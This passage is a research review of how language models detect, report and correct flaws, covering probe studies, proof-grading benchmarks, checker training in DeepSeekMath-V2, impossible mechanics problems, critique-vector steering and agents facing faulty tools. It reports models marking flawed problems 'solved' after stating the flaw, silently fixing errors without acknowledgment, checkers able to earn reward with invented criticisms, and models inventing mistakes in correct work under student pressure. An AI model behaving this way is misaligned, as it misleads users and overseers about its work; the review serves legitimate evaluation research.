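Sun and colleagues trained probes for four openly available models to test whether the models represent flawed reasoning as flawed. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to make a prediction, in this case whether the reasoning is sound. They trained each probe on sound solutions that the model accepted and flawed solutions that it rejected. The probe for GPT-oss-20B classified new cases of these two kinds with about 89% accuracy, but its accuracy fell below 50% on flawed solutions that the model had accepted.

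Sun and colleagues conclude that a right answer can corrupt the model's representation of the reasoning. However, the probe was trained only on sound solutions that the model accepted and flawed ones that it rejected. It could have learned to predict the model's verdict instead of the soundness of the reasoning, in which case it would misjudge the flawed solutions that the model accepted. As GPT-oss-20B reasoned about a solution it would wrongly accept, the probe's estimate that the solution was sound rose from about 0.5 to more than 0.8. The right answer could have caused that rise, but the probe could also have been tracking the model's verdict as it formed.

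A second probe avoids this problem because its training data included wrongly accepted solutions labelled as flawed. Across all such solutions, it did little better than chance in GPT-oss-20B. But its results varied widely between kinds of flaw.

| Flaw | Detected by GPT-oss-20B | Detected by the probe | Detected by Qwen3-235B | Detected by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 94% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
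| Missing premise | 68% | 66% | 73% | 78% |
| Shuffled steps | 23% | 84% | 50% | 93% |
| Missing step | 41% | 57% | 38% | 70% |

A probe trained on the activations of GPT-oss-20B identified most shuffled solutions, although the model itself rejected fewer than a quarter of them. This does not prove that the model detected that they were invalid, since the probe may have learned to identify an unusual order that the model treated as harmless. For missing premises, the probe did about as well as the models, so the models probably failed to detect many of these flaws at all. If they were solving the problems independently, the missing fact should have stopped them, but they may have taken it from the solution they were checking.

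In the most direct test of the bias, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and raised each whole-number answer by one. They recorded the activations that the new answer produced, then inserted them while the model read the original solution. This technique, called patching, makes the model process the original solution as if its answer were wrong.

| Model | Verdicts changed by editing the answer in the text | Verdicts changed by patching every layer | Verdicts changed by patching one layer |
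|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 70% | 56% | 14% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81% | 81% | 47% |
| Qwen3-4B | 51% | 52% | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87% | 86% | 44% |

Patching all the layers (the successive stages of a model's processing) changed more than half of the verdicts in every model, so the answer clearly affects the verdict. But a checker should reject a solution with a wrong answer, so these changes don't show that the right answer had hidden the original flaw. In one example, the original solution used empty jargon to simplify an algebraic expression. After patching, GPT-oss-20B rejected the solution because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, and did not object to the jargon.

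A more informative test would count how often the patched model names the original flaw. If it does so more often than before, the right answer must have been keeping the model from naming it. If it only objects to the new number, the model may never have noticed the flaw.

### Missing a flaw or excusing it

A checker that gives full marks to a solution with a missing step may have overlooked the gap, or may have seen it and thought it too small to matter. People were also close to chance on missing steps, which suggests that many of these flaws were hard to notice or easy to forgive. Few teachers would object to Henry's missing subtraction. It might not count as an error under the rules that Yeadon and colleagues used for physics solutions, which give the benefit of the doubt to plausible claims that are not fully justified. The mathematicians who read students' proofs also disagreed about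 how much a proof could leave out.

The grading instructions are clearer about some flaws than others. One of the six worked examples shows a shuffled solution that earns 1 point, and another shows a solution with an invented premise that earns none. No example shows a missing step, although the instructions list "logical leaps" as a reason for a low grade. A model that accepts shuffled steps therefore contradicts a clear example, but accepting a missing step may only reflect a generous reading of the rule. The four open models also received stricter instructions to reject any solution with a logical gap, even if its answer was right, but they still accepted many such solutions.

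Some of the difference between models and people comes from how readily they flag a solution. People caught 74.5% of the flaws behind right answers and wrongly flagged 16.9% of the sound solutions, which gives them a d′ of about 1.6. The models wrongly flagged between 3.4% and 9.5% of the sound solutions. GPT-5 caught only 51.6% of the flaws, but the range of the models' false alarm rates puts its d′ between 1.35 and 1.87. It may therefore be about as good as people at telling flawed solutions from sound ones, but flag solutions less readily. The same calculation gives Claude Fable 5 a d′ of at least 2.3 and o1 a d′ of at most 1.2.

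These comparisons are rough. Combining the answers of 195 people with different criteria tends to lower their d′. The models were at a disadvantage because their test included competition problems, while people saw only items based on grade-school problems.

### How large is the production-evaluation gap?

The production-evaluation gap for people is 80.8% minus 74.5%, or 6.3 percentage points. For Claude Fable 5 it is at least 11 points, even though it did better than people at both tasks. A model can therefore have a large gap because it solves problems extremely well, rather than because it checks solutions badly. GPT-5 and o1, by contrast, solved more problems than people did but detected fewer flaws.

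Sun and colleagues also scored solving and checking by different standards. They marked a solver right if the final answer was right, whatever the reasoning, but required a checker to judge the reasoning. A solution with the right answer but a missing step would therefore earn the solver full credit, while a checker would be expected to reject it. Marking the solvers' reasoning as well would probably reduce the gap between solving and checking, though it is hard to say by how much.

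Sun and colleagues suspect that training that rewards right answers causes the gap, but they did not compare models trained in different ways. Newer models did better, especially on missing premises and shuffled steps. Sun and colleagues suggest that some developers may already have found training methods that help.

The experiment shows that several strong solvers accept many flawed arguments that lead to right answers, so their near-perfect detection of wrong answers is a poor guide to how they judge reasoning. It shows less clearly how often they miss a flaw and how often they notice one but accept the argument anyway.

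### Proofs with planted errors

In a proof problem, the question usually states the conclusion, so reaching it earns no credit. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested models on 48 attempts at the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They took correct proofs and planted errors designed to lose particular marks, such as applying a lemma without justification. Two experts graded each proof from 0 to 7.

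The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference in marks) / (average squared difference if the marks were paired at random)

Kappa is 1 if two graders always agree and 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict. Squaring the size of each disagreement makes one disagreement of four marks count as much as sixteen disagreements of one mark. The experts' kappa was 0.76, and they were within one mark of each other on 85% of the proofs.

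All the models agreed less well with the experts. Their kappa stayed below 0.70 even when they had a correct proof and the marking scheme, and no model exceeded 0.53 without them. The experts' marks followed the marking scheme, so the fairer comparison is with the models that had it. With only 48 proofs, the gap between the experts and the best models could be partly chance, but most models were much further behind.

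Models also differed in how leniently they graded. With the marking scheme and one grading attempt, Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.35 marks too many on average and Kimi K2.5 gave 2.24 too many. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave 0.69 too few. This is consistent with the results of Yeadon and colleagues, where it objected to nearly every physics solution it checked.

Kappa measures grading rather than detection, so a model could find every planted error and still disagree with the experts about how many marks to deduct for each. Some of the disagreement was probably about deductions, because a different way of choosing the mark often helped. Ospanov and colleagues had a model write a defence of every mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly judge how fair the defences were. Gemini 3 Pro's kappa was 0.63 with this method, compared with between 0.44 and 0.46 with majority votes. The method made almost no difference to DeepSeek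 V4 Flash, which was already at 0.66. It needs a correct proof for comparison, so it would not help with a new theorem.

### Proofs that models wrote themselves

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than mistakes models make naturally. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,300 proofs that five models wrote for 272 university-level problems. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs and passed 67.7% of them. Seven models then graded the same proofs.

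The best of these judges, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed. Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. Gonzalez and colleagues also report how many proofs each judge passed in total, which is enough to calculate the remaining false alarm rates and then d′.

| Judge | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs failed (hit rate) | Sound proofs failed (false alarm rate) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
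| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 62.0% | 9% | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 72.2% | 60.4% | 12% | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 25.2% | 2% | 1.3 | 1.3 |

DeepSeek V3 caught more than twice as many flawed proofs as Llama 4 Maverick, but its d′ was only slightly higher. The main difference was that Llama needed much more evidence before failing a proof. DeepSeek V3 also came closest to the experts' overall pass rate, but that is a poor measure of agreement because opposite errors partly cancel out. It passed about 40% of the flawed proofs and failed 12% of the sound ones.

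The judges tended to overrate proofs in combinatorics, where an argument often has to construct a new object or count cases. In complex analysis, several were harsher than the experts, who allowed proofs to omit routine steps. The models that Sun and colleagues tested made the opposite mistake when they accepted solutions to school problems with missing steps. How much a solution can omit depends on what its readers know, and models can be either stricter or more lenient about this than experts.

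More specific grading instructions made little difference. The correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's scores and the experts' was 0.67 when its rubric penalised using advanced theorems without proof, and 0.69 under a general rubric. The experts had graded with the general rubric, so the model might not have agreed with them more closely even if it had followed the new instructions perfectly. Asking for a pass or fail did not remove the leniency either. Two judges, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, gave slightly higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting.

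All seven judges are older than the leading models of late 2026, so their error rates are probably worse than those of current models.

### Research proposals

Expert opinion may be the only standard available for judging a research proposal, whereas a proof is sound or unsound even when experts disagree about it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

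Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, their preferences agreed with those of other researchers only 53% of the time. Of the disagreements, 23% came from different expectations about whether a method would work, 21% from different views of what makes research valuable, and 17% from one researcher misreading the proposal.

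To get more reliable comparisons, Baig, Joren and Benton kept only the 92 pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best of the models, agreed 60% of the time. Most of the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were leading models on general tests of AI agents.

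Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered its original question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 correctly judged 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Given its overall score of 60%, it must have correctly judged only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Reversing the order of the proposals also changed the models' estimates by up to 25 points.

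The results do not show that models are bad at finding flaws in research. Each estimate has a margin of about ten points either way, and a preference may reflect a proposal's importance or novelty rather than a mistake. The proposals had also passed several rounds of selection by Opus 4.6, so weaknesses obvious to a model would have been less likely to remain. This makes the test harder for models that tend to miss the same weaknesses as Opus 4.6.

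Other evidence suggests that models can identify specific problems in research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents wrote papers on questions from unpublished studies. AI reviews of these papers raised many of the problems that human experts later raised.

Models do better when they are judged by experimental results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design successive experiments for eight AI research tasks while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best human attempts, needing less than half as much computing power to reach the same results. These scores are not comparable with the results for proposals, which measure agreement with ten people, so the difference is not evidence of another gap between production and evaluation.

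### Training a model to check

Models trained to judge reasoning still missed many flaws in tests by Sun and colleagues, although such training should help if models check badly because they have had little practice. The tests covered three process reward models, which learn to score each step of a solution and so seem well suited to checking, and one model trained to grade whole solutions. The four models caught only 42% to 68% of the flaws behind right answers and 18% to 49% of the missing steps.

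Sun and colleagues suggest two reasons. A process reward model may give too little weight to earlier steps, so it accepts a step that is true in itself but does not follow from them. Its training labels may also be misleading if, like Math-Shepherd's, they come from another model's attempts to continue the solution. A strong model can fill in a missing step or reorder a shuffled solution as it continues, so it still reaches the right answer and the faulty step gets a good label. These explanations are plausible, but Sun and colleagues did not test them.

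Ospanov and colleagues trained two small models on artificial proofs with planted errors and known marks. When the models were given a correct proof and marking scheme, training raised kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, from 0.02 to 0.35 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.36 to 0.47 for Qwen3.5-27B. Before training, the smaller model gave 3.2 marks too many on average, and afterwards 0.3 too many, so much of what it learned may have been how strictly to grade. Without the correct proof and marking scheme, both models remained close to chance, with kappas of 0.07 and 0.06.

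In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a checker that did not need a correct proof for reference. Experts scored proofs as 1 if they were complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed. The checker had to describe any problems and predict the score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the experts'.

A checker can earn this reward in full without finding the real error. If a proof contains a false step on line 10 and the checker invents an error on line 3, it can still correctly predict a score of 0. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts judge the checker's criticisms, then trained a second checker to judge whether the reported problems were real and justified the score. They multiplied the original reward by the second checker's rating, so an accurate score earned little if the criticism was invented.

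The average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the predicted scores stayed the same. A checker can therefore get better at explaining its verdicts without the verdicts becoming more accurate. However, the second checker supplied both the ratings and part of the reward, so some of the improvement may come from learning to write criticisms that it rates highly.

Shao and colleagues also trained a model to write proofs and assess them. Before this training, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the separate checker easily found flaws. The new reward weighted the proof at 0.76 and the self-assessment at 0.24. The table shows the reward when the model's verdict is completely right or completely wrong and its analysis is otherwise perfect.

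| Proof | Model's verdict on it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 1.00 |
| Complete | Fundamentally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fundamentally flawed | Fundamentally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fundamentally flawed | Complete | 0 |

A model that cannot solve a problem therefore gets a higher reward for admitting it than for claiming success. But it gets the highest reward for finding and fixing the flaws in its proof before it answers.

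The resulting system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the highest human score was 90. Experts confirmed these results. On the hardest problems, the system wrote many proofs, checked each one 64 times and used the criticisms to write better versions. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved passed all 64 checks. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its attempt.

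This is good evidence that a trained checker can help a model write sound proofs. It is less direct evidence of how well the checker detects flaws, because Shao and colleagues do not report its hit and false alarm rates separately. The system could also discard a sound proof that the checker wrongly rejected and try again, whereas a teacher or referee must judge fairly the proof they are given.

Repeated checking can compensate for a low detection rate if the checks fail independently. A checker with a 10% chance of noticing a flaw on each attempt would have a 99.9% chance of noticing it at least once in 64 attempts. But all 64 checks come from the same model, and if that model shares the misconception behind the flaw, it may miss the flaw every time.

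## Noticing, reporting and correcting a flaw in current models

When a model gives full marks to a flawed solution, the verdict alone doesn't show whether it missed the flaw or noticed it and let it pass. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, distinguished these cases by examining what 14 models wrote about problems that have no solution. The flaw was in the question rather than in someone's answer, so the models had to notice it while trying to solve the problem.

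### Stating a contradiction and still reporting a solution

Yang and Wang wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair contains a valid problem and a version in which one changed value or assumption makes the situation impossible. In one pair, a loaded beam rests on a bed that can push it up but cannot pull it down, and the mechanics imply that its left end should lift by 3.49 mm. The valid problem includes a gauge reading that matches this, while in the impossible one the end is reported to have moved down by 2.84 mm.

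Each reply had to end with a status, either "solved" or "cannot solve". Nothing in the instructions said that a problem might be flawed. Yang and Wang counted a reply as a rejection if it chose "cannot solve" or withheld an answer, and they sorted the misses into three classes:

- Noted: the reply states the flaw but reports the problem as solved. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote that the gauge reading was inconsistent with the mechanics, then ignored the reading and solved the rest.
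- Misjudged: the model makes a check that reveals the flaw but draws the wrong conclusion. Claude Sonnet 5 took the reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down.
- Unexamined: the reply neither checks for the flaw nor mentions it. Claude Haiku 4.5 simply built its answer on the reading.

The table shows what five models did with the 30 impossible problems, and how many of the matching valid problems they solved.

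| Model | Valid problems solved | Rejected | Noted | Misjudged | Unexamined | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 | 28 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29 | 23 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16 | 3 | 2 | 14 | 5 | 6 |

Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 missed 12 of 90 impossible problems between them, and all 12 replies stated the flaw. In 11 of the 12, the model answered a corrected version of the problem. Eight involved the gauge, which a human engineer might also decide to distrust. Anyone reading the whole reply would notice the contradiction, but a program that read only the status would count the problem as solved. Opus 4.8's behavior was harder to defend because, in five of the eight misses where it noted the flaw, it gave numbers for the impossible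 situation itself, such as the bending moment left in a beam by a load that would already have made it collapse.

A rejection doesn't prove that a model noticed the flaw. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of the impossible problems, but it also rejected 14 of the valid ones, and the only reason it gave each time was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. The other 13 models named the planted flaw in 275 of their 279 rejections.

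Two language models assigned the misses to the three classes and agreed well with each other, but no human expert checked their assignments. The rejection rates were also unstable. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the impossible problems in three runs, then only 12 in a later run with the same instructions. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or whether its answers vary that much between runs.

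### What a warning changes

Yang and Wang also tried a warning on nine of the pairs. It told the models to check for missing, contradictory or impossible data, and it replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and a space to name the defect. Every model that had missed a flaw now rejected more of the impossible problems. Opus 5 went from rejecting three of the nine to rejecting all nine, Opus 4.8 from one to nine and Sonnet 5 from none to eight. But five models raised more false alarms, up to three in nine valid problems. GPT-5.5 had already rejected all nine impossible problems without the warning. With the warning, it solved the valid problem and rejected its impossible partner in only four pairs, down from seven.

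A later experiment changed only the status field and gave no instruction to check. The quota for Sonnet 5 ran out partway through, so its figures cover 16 pairs instead of 30.

| Model | Impossible problems rejected | Valid problems solved | Both right in the same pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12, then 30 | 28, then 30 | 12, then 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9, then 30 | 24, then 19 | 8, then 19 |
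| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27, then 30 | 29, then 25 | 26, then 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0, then 15 | 11, then 7 | 0, then 7 |

If a model has already written down the contradiction, the new field probably changes only how the model reports it. That can't fully explain Opus 4.8's results, because in most of its earlier misses it hadn't mentioned the flaw. Yang and Wang suggest that being able to answer "flawed" may also prompt a model to look for flaws. The drop in valid problems solved is hard to explain if the field affects only reporting, and it means that a higher rejection rate is not always an improvement.

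The same models did far better when asked to check a worked solution. On a set of simpler problems, 12 of 13 models flagged at least 19 of the 21 solutions that contained one wrong step, and only GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged any of the sound versions. Sonnet 5 caught all 21 flawed solutions but, without a warning, rejected only 5 of 20 impossible problems on the same topics. The comparison is loose because a wrong step and a false premise are different kinds of flaw. Still, a model's failure to object while solving is evidently a poor guide to what it would catch when checking.

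### Correcting a mistake without mentioning it

A model can also reach the right answer after a mistake it never acknowledges. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, studied models that write out their reasoning before giving a separate final answer. They had GPT-5 write the start of the reasoning, including an arithmetic mistake, and let the model being studied continue from there.

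In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted reasoning contains the error 3 + 4 = 6. The model continued from this error, found that 10 eggs were left and concluded that Janet earns $20. Then, in its final answer, it wrote that 3 + 4 = 7 and that she earns $18, without commenting on the change.

Three versions of DeepSeek R1 silently corrected the mistake on 55% to 78% of school problems and 41% to 59% of harder ones. On the school problems, they corrected it openly in less than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B backtracked in its reasoning more often, but it also silently corrected the mistake on 20% of the school problems. Tsui's test of the self-correction blind spot scored only whether a model reached the right answer, so it would have counted these silent corrections as successes.

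Phan and colleagues conclude that the models detect the mistake internally. A simpler possibility is that they redo the problem when they write the final answer. A model that calculates 3 + 4 afresh will get 7 whether or not it has noticed the earlier 6. To test this, the researchers hid the question, so that the model had only the faulty reasoning. The largest R1 model still recovered in 67% of the school problems, compared with 74% when it could see the question. But the faulty reasoning still includes the three eggs Janet eats and the four she bakes with, which is all the model needs to redo the sum. In another version, the final answer had to begin "Based on my thinking above", and the same model still recovered 63% of the time. That makes it less likely that the models ignore their reasoning altogether, but they could still be taking the facts from it and repeating the arithmetic.

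Silent recovery is much rarer when the mistakes are the models' own. Phan and colleagues report that it happened in at most 1.9% of ordinary runs, but this is a share of all problems, including those where the reasoning was right to begin with, as it usually was. Their figures imply that the four models recovered 5% to 11% of the time on school problems where the reasoning went wrong. The inserted mistakes were slips in simple sums, which any of these models can redo correctly, whereas a model that has misunderstood a problem is likely to misunderstand it again in its final answer.

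### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues looked for the silent correction in the models' internal activity. They took 1,000 school problems and recorded each model's average activity while it wrote a right final answer, once after sound reasoning and once after reasoning with an uncorrected mistake. The critique vector is the average difference between the two:

v = average of (activity after faulty reasoning − activity after sound reasoning)

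To steer a model, they added a multiple of this vector to its activity at one layer:

steered activity = activity + αv

A positive α should make the model more critical and a negative α less so. Consistent with this, the vector makes words such as "Wait" and "however" more likely in the largest R1 model, and "wrongly" and "Nope" more likely in Qwen3-4B.

Steering changed how well the models handled errors. With α at 1, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on problems with an inserted mistake rose from 77% to nearly 90%, and with α at −1 it fell to just over 50%. On ProcessBench, where the checker must name the first wrong step, positive steering raised accuracy on flawed solutions by about 5 percentage points. The F1 score, which also counts sound solutions, rose by about 2 points in all four models, and negative steering lowered it by 2 to 5. Adding the model's internal representation of the word "wrong"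 had no consistent effect, so the vector does more than introduce the idea of an error.

It is less clear that the vector represents detection. The models were already writing the right answer when the researchers recorded their activity, and in one condition that answer contradicted the reasoning before it. The vector could represent this contradiction, which would also explain "however". The vector may also make models more likely to object without making them better at telling flawed solutions from sound ones. Positive steering made Qwen3-4B reject more sound solutions, and if a model starts out too lenient, lowering its threshold for rejecting solutions can raise F1 by itself.

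Phan and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate the two kinds of activity, then applied it to cases where the model had not recovered from the inserted mistake. If the classifier responded only to successful correction, it should have put nearly all of these with the sound reasoning. Instead it labelled 64% to 68% of them as recoveries. The researchers describe this as close to the 50% expected by chance, but it suggests that the classifier was partly responding to the faulty reasoning. A new classifier, trained only on cases with faulty reasoning, separated recoveries from failures well. But those two groups also differ in whether the final answer is right, so it may have learned to recognise that difference.

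### Detecting an error without correcting it

Mukherjee and Ghosh (2025), in *mmJEE-Eval*, tested models on 1,460 questions from the entrance exam for India's leading technical institutes, presented as images. They asked six of the models whether their own wrong solutions contained an error, and separately asked them to correct errors. On average, the models detected 52.9% of the errors. Mukherjee and Ghosh report that the models corrected only 8% of those they detected.

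In their results table, however, the 8% is the average score on the separate correction test, which did not depend on detection. When the researchers asked for a correction only after the model had detected an error, the average was 3.5%. They describe this figure in one place as a share of detected errors and in another as a share of all errors. If it is a share of all errors, the models corrected only about 7% of those they detected.

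| Model | Questions answered correctly | Errors detected | Errors corrected (separate test) | Errors corrected (after detection) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 VL 7B | 10.6% | 66.1% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| InternVL3 78B | 22.2% | 30.3% | 8.5% | 1.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40.4% | 72.6% | 5.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5 | 83.9% | 21.9% | 20.8% | 5.2% |

GPT-5 detected the smallest share of its errors but corrected the largest share. It got only the hardest questions wrong, so its mistakes may have been harder to spot, but its greater ability helped it fix some of them. Qwen2.5 VL detected two-thirds of its errors but rarely corrected them, as might be expected of a model that could answer only about a tenth of the questions.

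The detection figures cover only wrong solutions, so they don't measure how often Qwen2.5 VL flags correct ones. The model may therefore be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

Mukherjee and Ghosh blame the low correction rates on poor metacognition, because trying again helped much more than correction did. With three attempts, Qwen2.5 VL's score rose from 10.6% to 41.2%. But the higher score counts a question as solved if any of the three attempts is right. Picking out the right attempt requires the answer key, which a model correcting its own work doesn't have.

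### Rejecting correct work under pressure

Students often bring a tutor correct work that they have come to doubt. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 200 problems about trusses, which are frameworks of straight bars joined at their ends. A program generated a student's solution to each problem, sometimes with an error. The errors included getting a sign wrong when balancing the forces on the whole truss and mixing up which bars were being stretched and which squeezed.

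When the student asked "Is my work correct?", the models detected the error and named the right step in 90.4% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of error. Taken together, the models called only 30 of 2,795 flawed solutions correct, and most of their failures were in naming the step. However, the errors were easy to find because each solution came in numbered steps and the error was almost always in the first or second.

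In another condition the student's work was correct, but the message began "I know my answer is wrong." The student added that friends, the professor and the answer key all disagreed, asked where the mistake was, and asked not to be told that the work looked right. Many models then claimed to find a mistake. On problems that each model had solved itself, Gemini 4 Argon rejected 1.6% of the correct solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash 50.0%. A model's skill at solving problems did not reliably predict whether it would confirm correct solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the problems but confirmed only 78.0% of the correct solutions, while Claude Fable 5.1 solved fewer (86.0%) and confirmed more (92.5%).

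The pressure may have lowered the models' criterion for reporting a flaw. A checker should need less evidence to report a flaw when it has good reason to expect one, and disagreement from both a professor and an answer key would be a very good reason. But a truss problem has an exact answer, and a model that can work it out should trust the calculation over the student's report.

Apostolakis and colleagues ran only two of the four conditions needed to show that the criterion moved, so it is hard to be sure that it did. The table gives the share of solutions that the 13 models together called wrong.

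| | Student asks neutrally | Student insists the work is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed work | 99% | Not tested |
| Correct work | Not tested | 21% |

Apostolakis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether pressure causes models to reject correct solutions or whether the models would reject them anyway. For example, if a model rejects 25% of correct solutions under pressure, the pressure would explain most of those rejections if the model rejected only 2% when asked neutrally, but none if it rejected 25% either way. Even a neutral condition for correct work would show only whether pressure causes false alarms. To tell whether pressure shifts the models' criterion for rejecting a solution or makes them worse at judging, researchers would also need to test flawed work under pressure, preferably with errors subtle enough that the models miss some of them when asked neutrally.

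Six of the models also did Yang and Wang's solution-checking task, and none wrongly flagged any of its 21 sound solutions. Under pressure from the student, the same six failed, on average, to confirm 12% of the correct truss solutions. The comparison is indirect because the problems and settings were different, but it makes it more likely that the pressure mattered.

Pressure could also lead a model to report a mistake without changing what it concludes about the solution. The student asked for a mistake and said that reassurance would be useless, so a model might name one to be helpful even though its own calculation still supported the solution. Grading the explanations might have shown how often this happened, but Apostolakis and colleagues did not grade them.

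### Noticing a fault in the middle of a task

Models increasingly work as agents, using software tools to book travel, edit files or place trades. They have to notice problems in what a tool returns while they work. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, planted faults in the tools that six models used for 24 such tasks. Some faults produced an error message, for example because a tool had timed out or disappeared. With others, the tool appeared to work but returned a wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing.

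The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a silent wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked properly. Using that as the false alarm rate gives a d′ of about 2.0 for faults with an error message and 0.8 for silent ones. The models detected silent faults, but not very well.

Kraishan instructed two closely related models to check, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected. Their detection of silent faults barely changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%, though the instruction may work for other models. In an earlier experiment that Kraishan cites, a short disclaimer did help models catch silent errors, but those models had been asked to judge a single result.

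Yang and Wang's warning may have worked better because their models had what they needed to find the flaw. The loads and the properties of the beam show that its end must lift, whatever the gauge reads. An agent that asks for a share price and gets one that is 30% too high may have nothing to compare it with, and telling it to check doesn't change that. Some of the silent faults could be caught from context, such as a fuel level higher than the tank can hold. Kraishan does not estimate how many, and even a perfect checker might have scored well below 100%.

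Kraishan compared three reasoning models with versions of the same or closely related models that reason less before acting. The reasoning models noticed 9.3 percentage points fewer of the faults but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered about equally often, meaning they left the files, bookings or accounts in the same state as in a run without the fault. A changed action is therefore poor evidence that an agent has noticed a fault. Kraishan judged noticing from what the agents wrote, so the results could also miss faults that an agent noticed but did not mention.

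### How far the likeness to people goes

People also correct errors without noticing them, as in the antisaccade experiment, where they had to look away from a target. The models that silently changed 6 eggs to 7 did something similar, but probably for a different reason. People's quick corrections rely on evidence that the brain was still processing when they erred, whereas the models had all the facts from the start and wrote out a new calculation. The experimenters also asked people whether they had made an error, but Phan and colleagues judged the models' corrections to be silent from what the models wrote. If asked afterwards whether its reasoning contained a mistake, a model might well say yes.

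Models report flaws much as people reported their own errors in Steinhauser and Yeung's experiment, where the penalties strongly affected how many errors people reported. But the experiment's brain recordings suggest that people left errors unreported mainly when their evidence was weak. Claude Fable 5.1 had already stated the contradiction explicitly, so weak evidence cannot explain why it chose "solved". It may have taken "solved" to mean only that it had produced an answer.

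The reaction-time experiments that offered only two answers have no close counterpart to detecting an error without being able to correct it. The students who checked proofs come closer, since most of those who eventually rejected the proof of the converse could not say what was wrong with it. Gaps in knowledge could be enough to explain why both the students and the models got no further than detecting a flaw.

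Kraishan compares the agents' trust in silent faults with that of people who supervise automated systems. These people also tend to accept a wrong output when nothing marks it as wrong, though Kraishan adds that the mechanism may differ. People may do this partly because other tasks compete for their attention, which also makes them miss some of their own errors. The agents also had other work to do, but Kraishan did not vary how much. Showing the same models the same wrong values outside the task, with the same background information, would reveal whether the other work makes them more likely to accept those values.
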